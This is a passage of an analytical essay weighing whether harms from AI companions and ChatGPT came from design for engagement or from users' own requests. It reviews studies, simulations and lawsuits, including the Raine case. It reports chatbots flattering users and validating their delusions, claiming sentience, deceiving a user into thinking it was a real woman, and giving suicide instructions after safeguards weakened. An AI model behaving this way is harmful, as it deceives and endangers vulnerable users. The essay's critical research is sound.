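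Attachment that a user wanted is not a harm in itself. People grieve for a dog without concluding that they should never have had one. A better test than grief is whether a user who knows the facts regrets the relationship or only the way it ended. Those facts include the company's ability to change or withdraw a companion at any time, and users who learned this only in February 2023 could not have considered it beforehand.

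Attachment becomes harmful when it makes people lose something they would rather have kept, such as sleep, money or friends. A widower might talk to a companion every evening and give up his weekly card game. If he prefers the companion, and a version not built to maximize use would have been just as good company, the loss comes from his own requests. If he gets ready for the game each week but stays home because the companion pleads with him, the loss comes from something he did not ask for. Whether maximizing use caused that loss depends on why the companion pleads.

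### Studies that find relief from loneliness

Many people use companions because they are lonely, and some studies find that companions help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2025) reports the fifteen-minute experiment already described and a study that followed people who chatted with a companion daily for a week. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. The table lists these studies with the longer experiments on students and on Replika.

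| Study | Design | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues | Experiment comparing a chatbot, a stranger, YouTube and no activity | 15 minutes | The chatbot and the stranger relieved loneliness about equally |
| De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues | Daily chats with a companion | 1 week | People felt less lonely after chatting than before |
| Maples and colleagues | Survey of Replika users, with no comparison group | One survey | 3% said that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts |
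| Li | Experiment comparing a supportive bot, a fellow student and a journal | 2 weeks | The bot did no more for loneliness than the journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Experiment comparing Replika with word games | 3 weeks | No overall difference in loneliness |

There is good evidence that people feel relief just after a conversation, but the two longer experiments found no lasting advantage over a journal or a game. The survey is harder to interpret. Thirty people who already used Replika credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts, which is important, but nobody knows what would have happened to them without it. People whom the app had harmed may also have stopped using it before the survey.

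None of this contradicts the Character.AI cases. The experiments measured average effects on adults who used a chatbot for short, fixed periods, while Setzer and Peralta were children with unlimited access. Averages can also hide rare harm. If a companion seriously harmed 1 user in 1,000, a trial that gave the companion to 300 people would have about a 74% chance of including no one who was seriously harmed.

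The studies also don't establish what produces the benefit. A companion not built to maximize use might relieve loneliness just as well, in which case lonely users would lose nothing if developers stopped maximizing use. An experiment could compare the two kinds of companion over several months and record loneliness on days when people did not use the app, to show whether the relief lasts. Maximizing use gives a developer little reason to care about lasting relief, since someone who is no longer lonely may not need to come back.

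## Attributing the harms reported from ChatGPT

OpenAI offers ChatGPT for any task, and some people have come to harm after first using it for something ordinary. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents blame ChatGPT for his suicide, signed up for help with schoolwork. On Character.AI, people write characters that users can grow attached to, but nobody had written one for him.

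There is more public evidence about ChatGPT than about most companion apps. Users have donated their chat logs, researchers have compared versions of the model, and OpenAI employees have described how the company chose one update. This evidence suggests that flattery likely contributed to many of the delusions, and that weakened safeguards are the best-supported explanation in the Raine case. It is still unclear whether OpenAI's interest in return visits made either problem worse.

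### Reports of delusions

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told a mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits in another dimension. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. The reporters were looking for crises, so nobody can work out from their count how common such crises are or how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

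*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that chatbots harmed them. About half came from users and the rest from people who knew them. Clinicians judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 reports, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. About two thirds of the reports concerned ChatGPT, which may only reflect its popularity. Sixty reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but only 11 mentioned a psychotic disorder. The researchers could not check the diagnoses, and many accounts were too brief to show how firmly the person held a belief.

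Most people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. For much of that time, ChatGPT's default was GG, the over-agreeable version that OpenAI restored after withdrawing its April update. The timing fits the idea that flattery contributed to the delusions, but other explanations are possible. ChatGPT was gaining users quickly, and in April it began to draw on users' earlier chats. The survey opened in August 2025, so it may have attracted people whose troubles were recent.

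Most of these people probably did not ask for what harmed them. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether his formula works wants an accurate answer. If ChatGPT wrongly tells him that it does, and he then asks for a letter warning the authorities, he makes that second request because he believed the false answer. An investigator who started reading at the request for the letter would wrongly conclude that ChatGPT had only done what the user wanted.

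Role-play is harder to judge. One user whose chat logs researchers studied began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. A chatbot that stays in character is doing what such a user asked only until they stop pretending, and their wording may hardly change when they do.

### Chat logs from 19 people

Those logs come from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study of 391,562 messages from 19 people. The users or their relatives had reported psychological harm. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. A language model checked each message for 28 features, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. Its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time.

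Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. More than 70% of chatbot messages showed sycophancy (the paper also gives a figure of more than 80%). That category is broad, because it includes summarizing what the user just said to show understanding, which chatbots also do in harmless conversations.

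The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, and they had no comparison group of unharmed users. They can therefore describe what happened in these 19 cases but not how the cases differed from those of unharmed users. Heavy flattery, for example, might be just as common in the logs of people who were not harmed.

Moore and colleagues also found that conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. They suggest that such "tactics" may lead to excessive use. But the pattern appeared whether the user or the chatbot had expressed the interest, and a person who has fallen in love with a chatbot will have more to say to it. Even if the chatbot's affection prolonged conversations, OpenAI might not have chosen it for that reason. Given this finding, a developer who selected versions by conversation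 length could end up favouring affectionate ones without intending to.

#### Who kept the delusions going

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used logs from 19 people in much the same collection to estimate how users and chatbots influenced each other. Their statistical model treats each message that endorses a delusion as making later endorsements more likely, with an effect that fades. The table converts their averages into approximate changes in the odds that a message endorses a delusion.

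| Influence of earlier delusional messages | Odds multiplied by | Turns until half the effect of one message has faded |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's messages on its own later ones | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| User's messages on their own later ones | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Chatbot's messages on the user's | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| User's messages on the chatbot's | 1.3 | 0.5 |

A user's delusional message had the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but its average effect is low because it faded fastest. Over a whole conversation, the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier messages did the most to sustain the delusion. Mehta and colleagues conclude that people tended to start the sharp rises and chatbots to prolong them.

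If the chatbot's endorsements strengthened users' beliefs, it induced some of their later requests. A model can also stay consistent with its earlier messages without any reward for usage or approval, because pre-training teaches it to continue a text in keeping with what came before. Removing those rewards might make the model less likely to give a first endorsement without making it any better at recovering from one.

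The evidence for influence is that one party's earlier messages helped predict the other's later messages. Something outside the model, such as a worsening illness or a run of sleepless nights, could have affected both parties' messages. An experiment would show whether one party influenced the other, but it would be unethical to try to make people delusional.

### How flattery could mislead an ideal reasoner

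It is tempting to think that only a careless or unwell person could be talked into a false belief this way. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested that idea in a simulation. Their user is an ideal reasoner, who changes her beliefs by exactly the amount that the evidence warrants. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which they are, and starts out evenly divided. Each round of conversation has four steps:

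1. She states an opinion. If she is 60% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 60% chance of saying so.
2. The chatbot privately collects two pieces of evidence, such as news reports. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π, it behaves sycophantically and reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make this up. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
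4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Under these settings, each reply suggesting that vaccines are dangerous multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), and each reply suggesting that they are safe divides those odds by 1.5. The calculation below shows how her confidence grows.

| Replies for the false belief, minus replies against it | Confidence that vaccines are dangerous |
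|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 8 | 96% |
| 12 | 99% |

With an impartial chatbot, six replies in ten push a simulated user towards the truth, and she has less than a 1% chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the false belief. A sycophantic chatbot supports whatever she says. After one reply in favour of the false belief, she is more likely to voice it again, which brings another reply in its favour. The chatbot does not aim to convince her of anything in particular, and many of the simulated users ended up firmly convinced of the truth instead.

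Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π, the share of replies that were sycophantic. Even when a tenth of replies were sycophantic, users reached 99% confidence in the false belief significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users reached that level of confidence.

The team then tried two remedies. A chatbot that could report only true evidence misled fewer people, but it still misled some by choosing which truths to mention. Users also did much better when they knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how sycophantic it was as they went along. They remained at some risk when up to half of the replies were sycophantic. Above that level, they could detect the flattery more easily and began to discount what the chatbot told them. Real users can have trouble acting on such suspicions.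 Eugene Torres, a New York accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, eventually suspected that his chatbot was flattering him, but his delusions continued.

The simulated user wanted the truth and never asked for agreement, so the harm did not come from the chatbot doing what she asked. The simulation doesn't show whether the harm came from maximizing use, because her beliefs would change in the same way whether the chatbot became sycophantic through approval training, optimization for usage or pre-training.

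Chandra and colleagues seem to go too far in regarding their results as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. Their simulated user has no other source of information, whereas the recruiter could have shown his formula to a mathematician. The simulation shows that flattery can mislead someone who reasons well, but its settings are arbitrary, so it can't show how often this happens.

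### Comparing versions of ChatGPT

If one version of ChatGPT encourages delusions much more than another, something OpenAI changed between them must be responsible. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 through both the chat interface at chatgpt.com and the application programming interface (API), which lets software send messages directly to a model. Most researchers use the API for testing.

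Another model, Kimi K2, played a user who was drawn to conspiracies, showed signs of mania or had a pseudoscientific theory. Research assistants pasted its messages into the chat interface by hand. The team ran 56 conversations of 20 turns, 14 with each tested model in each setting. The research assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and for protective behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

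In the chat interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. Both models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mainly near the start of a conversation and GPT-5 mainly near the end, when the simulated user was usually in more serious trouble. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of flattery per reply.

GPT-4o also showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. The difference for GPT-5 was smaller and in the opposite direction. OpenAI presents the API versions as equivalents of the chat models, so the gap probably comes from instructions, filters or other parts of the product around the model, rather than from the training rewards.

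GPT-5 also changed over time. When researchers tested it through the API in August 2025, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as protective behaviour. By October, protective behaviour was more common. A test in one month can't establish how ChatGPT would have answered someone two months earlier, so an investigator needs to know the exact version, the date and the interface.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used chat logs from 18 harmed users instead of a simulated user. They gave excerpts from the logs to older and newer models and had each model write the chatbot's next reply. Delusional content, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be conscious, appeared in 32% of the replies by GPT-4 Turbo, 50% of those by GPT-4o and 16% of those by GPT-5.4. It appeared in 86% of the original replies, but the researchers had picked those excerpts because they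 were harmful, so new replies from any model would probably have had a lower rate.

The rise with GPT-4o and the later fall suggest that OpenAI's choices affected how readily its models encouraged delusions, but they don't show which choices mattered. GPT-4o differed from the models before and after it in training data, reward signals and much else, and only OpenAI could test those changes one at a time.

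### OpenAI's estimates

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published by OpenAI in October 2025, estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations that contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

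Detecting something so rare produces many false alarms, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that 400 of every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 300 of them and wrongly flags 1 in 2,500 of the other users will flag about 700 people, or 0.07%. More than half of those flags would be mistakes, and the detector would miss 100 people who do show signs. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) adds that the 0.07% figure can't be used to separate psychosis from delusions associated with AI.

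Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill, because in any group of 800 million people, some will have psychosis or mania, and some of those will tell a chatbot about it. A low rate would not show that the company is blameless either, because even a small effect on so many users would harm many people. The estimates also date from after GPT-5 replaced GG in August, so they may not reflect how users were doing that spring.

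A better test would compare rates between the candidate versions in OpenAI's A/B tests. Suppose that after a month 0.07% of one randomly chosen group showed signs of psychosis or mania, against 0.05% of the other. Apart from chance, the difference of 0.02 percentage points would be due to the version, and would mean 160,000 people out of 800 million. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress in the spring of 2025. If it kept the chats from those tests, it could still search them.

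### Adam Raine

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in a California court on August 26 (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose account is not a court finding, he began talking in March with ChatGPT about suicide. They report that it sometimes suggested he call a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family and, near the end, gave him practical instructions.

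OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death of a teenager who died by suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argues that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. His family says in their suit that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*.

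Both counts could be accurate. A message that gives the number of a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, so some of the 1,275 mentions may come from the referrals that OpenAI cites in its defence. Neither count shows what ChatGPT wrote at the moments that mattered most. OpenAI says the family quoted selectively, and it has given the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check either account.

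The public arguments about the case contain four different alleged causes, which would each point to a different source.

| Alleged cause | Public evidence | Source, if the allegation is true |
|---|---|---|
| Design for attachment | His family's account that ChatGPT replaced his friends, and OpenAI's tracking of return visits | Usage, if OpenAI chose the design because it brought people back |
| Sycophancy | Altman's admission that recent updates were too sycophantic | Probably approval training |
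| Compliance with his requests | OpenAI's claim that he got around its safeguards | Request, if what he asked for was sincere |
| Safeguards that weakened in long conversations | OpenAI's acknowledgement that this can happen | Neither usage nor request |

#### Attachment and sycophancy

The family say that Adam "replaced virtually all human friendship and counsel for an AI companion", according to LexisNexis. Such attachment can develop without anyone planning it, as it did for some people who confided in general-purpose assistants because their friends seemed tired of listening. To show that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to encourage this attachment, the family would need evidence such as a test that led OpenAI to choose a warmer version because users returned to it more often.

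The Decoder reports that they also accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery. The best-documented example of that flattery, the HH update, came out in the last week of April, so it can't explain conversations that began in March. The GG update, from late March, is a more likely explanation.

#### Requests and safeguards

OpenAI blames "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT, among other things. According to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, the company says Adam broke its terms of use, which forbid users from bypassing its safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

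If Adam sincerely asked for instructions and got them, that part of the harm came from ChatGPT doing what he asked. That doesn't excuse OpenAI, because safeguards exist to stop an assistant from carrying out some sincere requests. Nothing OpenAI has said publicly suggests that he asked to be talked out of confiding in his family, so that part of the harm may have a different source. Earlier replies may also have influenced what he asked for. Nobody can ask him whether he would have come to regret his requests, so the best remaining evidence is his own messages, especially any in which he seemed to hope that somebody would stop him.

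On the day the family sued, OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* that "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI was describing the product in general, and does not accept that this degradation explains Adam's death.

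Independent tests support the admission. In *DelusionEval*, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation. In the logs from 19 users, people expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm after 56% of these messages and encouraged or facilitated it after about 10%.

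A usage measure could contribute to these harms without changing any of the dangerous replies. If OpenAI had favoured a version that kept people talking, more conversations would have reached the length at which safeguards fail. Some of the harm would then require both a long conversation and a weak safeguard, just as the lost sleep required both the companion's behaviour and the requests it had induced. Shortening the conversations or strengthening the safeguards would prevent that part of the harm.

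Morrin, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that people can also deteriorate through compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from others, even when the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. An investigator who looks only for overtly unsafe messages would miss such a case.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to the question of cause but don't settle it, because months of the wrong replies can put someone already at risk in greater danger. The useful comparison is between what happened to Adam and what would have happened if ChatGPT's safeguards had held. An expert with the full transcripts could at least identify where the two would have diverged.

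*OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also relies on Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for what other people post on them. If OpenAI won on that ground, it would avoid liability, but the ruling would not establish what caused the death.

### Later suits in California

Seven more suits, filed in November 2025, alleged dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. By February 2026 a court had coordinated several of the cases in a single California proceeding, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The company asked people to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often leave out much of what happened.

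Three of the newest suits show how much cases can differ on whether the user asked for the responses blamed for the harm. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents the plaintiffs, announced them in October. According to his lawyers, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, died by suicide after ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If the transcripts confirm that he did not raise the subject, then he did not ask for those conversations. The transcripts would also show whether the idea that life was suffering came from ChatGPT or from something he had read and asked about.

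Mariah Hill longed to communicate with a loved one who had died, and her lawyers say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left her with psychosis. ChatGPT did what she asked if she requested an imagined conversation and knew it was imagined. But if it told her that the dead person was really answering, it deceived her, so her later requests for more were not sincere. Garrett Works, whose lawyers also allege psychosis, wanted a reliable source of information, so a false answer presented as fact would not be what he asked for.

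Tech Justice Law says OpenAI designed its models to exploit people's vulnerabilities "to keep them in conversation". Its announcement includes no evidence for this from training or version testing, though the complaints may contain some, or it may emerge later.

### The suits by state attorneys general

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states share the same lawyers and that large parts of the complaints are identical. The states' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among eight separate investigations would be. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims.

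The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say it encouraged delusions, failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice, and damaged critical thinking. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, and raise concerns about AI agents that act against their users' intentions.

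This list mixes harms from several sources. Bad tax advice is usually an error, like a wrong medicine dose. Damage to critical thinking could come from an assistant that did exactly what people asked. The states don't need to separate these sources to win on their main claim, that the company misled people about safety, because that claim doesn't depend on what made the product dangerous.

The source matters more for the states' claim that the sycophancy of some models, and their imitation of human emotion, are evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, makes a similar argument about the Raine case in its *Litigation Case Study*, which describes ChatGPT's humanlike design and flattery as ways to create artificial closeness.

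Flattery is poor evidence that a chatbot was designed to raise usage, since training on users' ratings can produce it without that aim. The humanlike tone is somewhat better evidence, because it was partly deliberate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's Model Behavior team had helped over the years to turn the chatbot from "a prudent robot" into a warm, empathetic friend. But people may make a product warmer because users find it pleasant or easier to talk to. The same team objected to HH partly because it was too eager to keep conversations going.

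The states would have a stronger case if they relied on the employees' accounts that HH brought people back more often. But HH was in use too briefly to explain most of the reported delusions. To make a case about those, the states would need OpenAI's test results for GG and the records of why the company kept that version.

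## Errors that follow from treating the two sources as one

The attorneys general suing OpenAI treat ChatGPT's flattery as evidence of a plan to raise usage. Some defenders of chatbots instead attribute the harm to what the user typed. Both sides treat the two sources of harm as one, which leads to four errors. Their conclusions may still be true, but they need different evidence.

### Inferring a usage target from harm or heavy use

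In *Medical Morality vs Chatbot Morality* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances and two colleagues write, "Maximizing screen time is the most fundamental goal of all chatbot programming". They argue that companies make chatbots flatter people because screen time determines profits and share prices, and that the flattery worsens delusions, mania and eating disorders. They cite reports of the harm but no record of how any company trained or selected a model. Two months earlier, a Psychiatric Times (2025) article on the same harms had called its own evidence "necessarily anecdotal".

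It is a mistake to infer from a company's profit motive that it programmed its chatbot to flatter users. A company that charges a flat subscription earns nothing extra from long sessions, and training a chatbot on users' approval can produce flattery on its own.

People can draw the same inference from a death. Steyer (2025), in *AI Companies’ Race for Engagement Has a Body Count*, describes the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment after a stroke. A Meta chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman and invited him to an apartment in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch the train and died. Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, says of Meta, "They chose to keep him engaged at any cost."

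Steyer's main evidence is a set of internal guidelines whose published excerpts did not forbid characters from claiming to be people, which shows a missing safeguard. Meta's own researchers have described building its AI characters to increase engagement, which is better evidence of a usage target. An investigator would still have to show that these researchers built the model Wongbandue talked to, and that characters claimed to be real more often because the claim raised use. A model that was only staying in character could also have told him that it was real.

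Heavy use is also a poor sign of what the company intended. In Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026), the forensic psychiatrist Joe Simpson expects companies to argue that excessive use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently. A chatbot can also become more flattering over a long conversation without anyone intending it. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that adding random text from made-up conversations made some models more likely to agree with the user.

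An invented calculation shows why some evidence is so much stronger. Suppose an investigator starts out 50% confident that a company aimed at usage.

| What the investigator finds | Chance of finding it if the company aimed at usage | Chance if it did not | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering replies | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| A record that staff chose a version because it brought people back | 30% | 1% | 97% |

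Flattery is common both in chatbots built to maximize use and in assistants that only do what they are asked, so finding it barely helps an investigator tell which kind was involved. A record showing that the developer chose a version because it increased use is rarer but almost conclusive about the developer's aim, though the investigator would still have to connect that version to the harm.

Frances and his colleagues came closer to this kind of evidence in a follow-up in Psychiatric Times, *Misguided Values of AI Companies and the Consequences for Patients* (2025). They cite the April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which they say OpenAI released because it would bring people back daily. Employees' accounts support part of that, although the update also did better in users' ratings. But they then say that the sycophancy of chatbots in general "is not a bug", which one update at one company can't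 establish.

Defenders can make the reverse mistake by treating better crisis replies as evidence against a harmful business model. A company can pursue usage and still improve those replies, especially when families are suing it. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*, for example, disputes the comedian John Oliver's suggestion that harm is part of the business model. It argues that companies willfully blind to safety would have improved their models very little, whereas many models now respond much better to suicidal users.

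### Assuming that an assistant without usage targets is safe

In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, Heath pressed Nick Turley about users' attachment to GPT-4o, and Turley said OpenAI had no "particular incentive for you to maximize the time you spend in the product". A week or two earlier, OpenAI had told users, "Our goals are aligned with yours." Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* promises to keep advertising out of Claude and says that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer".

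These statements can lead readers to conclude that the product is safe, though neither company says so. Anthropic mentions early research suggesting that models can reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable people. OpenAI admits that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Turley told Heath that even if a company has the right goals, people will use its product in ways it never intended.

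One error is to assume that a chatbot is harmless if its maker isn't trying to maximize use. The Turkish students who practised with a chatbot got the answers they wanted and then did worse in their exams. Subscriptions also give a company a reason to please its users, because people pay for what they like, even if the company doesn't care how much time they spend with the product. OpenAI was selling subscriptions when it released its most flattering update.

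A chatbot that was honest about being a machine might have saved Wongbandue, but it would not have helped the students, who were already using theirs as a tool. Even so, some critics of the industry share the hope that a modest product would be safe. Luria, in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, writes that people don't need AI to pretend to be a friend and that "we need it to be a tool".

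Turley described the attachment as "a side effect" that OpenAI should take seriously and study. Such a study could show that an assistant is safe. A company could give some people access now and others six months later, then compare their skills, false beliefs and regrets. It would have to report the results for vulnerable users separately, since an overall average could hide serious harm to a few of these users.

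### Treating a request as consent

The free-speech group FIRE opposes the lawsuits by adults who blame ChatGPT for delusions and distress. FIRE's *The case for treating adults as adults* argues that even a casual question "reflects a user's intent and expressive choice", and that adulthood includes "the freedom to err". In its court filing in the Raine case, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI blames Adam's death partly on his "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, among other kinds of misuse. Yet OpenAI's terms forbid bypassing its safeguards, so the company must have foreseen that some people would try.

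A person who makes a request agrees, at most, to the output they asked for. Someone who asks a companion chatbot for a story hasn't agreed to the test that led the developer to give it a clingy personality.

*Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that informed consent means nothing for people with dementia who cannot understand that they are talking to an AI. OpenAI doesn't consider its responsibility met just because ChatGPT does what a user asks. It says that when someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help the person think it through rather than give an answer.

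Investigators can soundly infer consent only if they know that the user asked for the harmful output, knew the relevant facts and had not been misled by earlier replies. A man in Oliver's program, quoted by Techdirt, comes close to meeting these conditions. He was caring for a wife with mental illness, missed being spoken to with affection and found that affection in a companion chatbot. He said, "I knew she was just an AI chatbot."

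Brown (2025), in *Sex Robots Are Here… and It's OK*, argues that if companions comfort the minority of adults who prefer them to people, "we should just let them be". This is a good argument against taking a companion away from someone like this man, but it doesn't justify a developer making the companion harder to leave.

FIRE's second argument, which doesn't depend on consent, is that American courts have long refused to hold speakers liable for the psychological effects of their speech, even when harm seemed foreseeable. If that protects chatbots too, it limits what a court can do about a harm without changing what caused it.

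### Judging a product by time spent

OpenAI says that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked, and Anthropic says the most useful interaction "might be a short one". Both statements are true with those qualifications, but it is an error to drop them and judge whether a chatbot helped by how long people use it. OpenAI's break reminders partly make this error, because they appear during long sessions.

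The time someone spends with a chatbot doesn't show what happened during it. One student may spend three hours having an assistant test her on French verbs, while another gets a finished essay in forty seconds and learns nothing. Some of Claude's users regretted sending a single message.

Session length can be a risk factor for harm and still be a poor test for it. If 2% of a chatbot's long sessions did harm, compared with 1% of its short ones, long sessions would be twice as likely to do harm, but 98% of them would do none.

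| Sessions | Number | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |
| Short | 9,000 | 90 | 8,910 |

A rule that flagged every long session would flag 1,000 sessions, 980 of them harmless, and would miss 90 of the 110 harmful sessions.

Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025) suggests dependence as a better sign of trouble, meaning that people keep using an app even after it has harmed their mental health. An investigator can look for this continued use and for failed attempts to stop.

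Very long hours are informative by themselves, because a person who talks to a chatbot for 16 hours a day has 8 left for sleep and everything else. When use is less extreme, the hours become informative once the investigator knows what they replaced.

### Whether any assistant is neutral

Many critics would reject separating the two sources. The Center for Humane Technology argues that chatbot companies still have an incentive to increase engagement and now compete for people's affection and intimacy instead of their attention. Zak Stein, a researcher quoted in TechRadar's *I looked into how AI chatbots respond to emotions*, calls this the "attachment economy".

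If they are right, no assistant is free of commercial influence. The person who decides what a helpful answer looks like works for a company with a product to sell. A preference for warmth or agreement can enter through the example answers and the instructions to annotators, long before anyone runs an A/B test. Pattie Maes, a guest on the Center's podcast, said that AI itself can be neutral. That may be true of the mathematics, but not of the products people use.

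Carlton, the Center's policy director, served as a technical expert in the Setzer and Raine cases. In *Reckless Race for AI Market Share Forces Dangerous Products on Millions* (2025), Carlton says OpenAI could have had ChatGPT simply answer Adam Raine's homework questions, but designed it to ask follow-up questions and extend the conversation. A good tutor also asks follow-up questions, so the behaviour alone doesn't show its purpose. Still, a developer could add such questions to keep students talking without ever measuring whether it worked.

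An investigator who finds no usage figures might conclude that a chatbot was not built to maximize use, even though its designers wanted people to stay longer. Designing a system to increase usage counts as engagement optimization even if nobody measures the result. The investigator therefore has to look for measurements, read the instructions to annotators, and ask what each feature was for.

With that correction, the distinction still holds. Companies also want things other than more usage, such as accurate answers, low computing bills and no lawsuits. Commercial pressure can also come from what users ask for. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025) says that "Friendliness drives engagement and revenue", and that complaints about GPT-5 led OpenAI to bring back the older, warmer model within about a day. Turley told Heath that usage was growing well at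 the time. If so, OpenAI was responding to what people said they wanted, not to a fall in use.

The test is harder to apply to competition between companies. *AI friends too cheap to meter* (jasmi.news) observes that consumers tend to choose chatbots that mirror their tone. Bernstein (2026) argues in *From Bans to Recalls* that no company selling companion bots can act safely alone, because it would lose to rivals competing for engagement.

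Suppose ten start-ups build companion chatbots to their founders' tastes, and none records usage. Nine run out of money. The tenth survives because its character happens to sulk when people leave, which keeps enough of them paying. Usage determines which product survives, although no developer selected for it.

That company would answer "no" to the usage question. The answer would be accurate about how the company built its product, but it wouldn't explain why the only companions lonely people can now buy are ones that sulk. The test was designed for a single product, so to detect selection by the market, someone would have to compare the products that survived with those that failed. Even then, the two sources would remain distinct, because the users never asked for the sulking.

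### Systems that create the requests they serve

Meetali Jain, the lawyer who founded Tech Justice Law, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (*Social media on steroids*, 2026) that about 250 people had contacted her organization about harm from chatbots. Their use typically began with holiday recommendations or dinner plans. At the height of a delusion or obsession, some chatted for 10, 12 or 16 hours a day.

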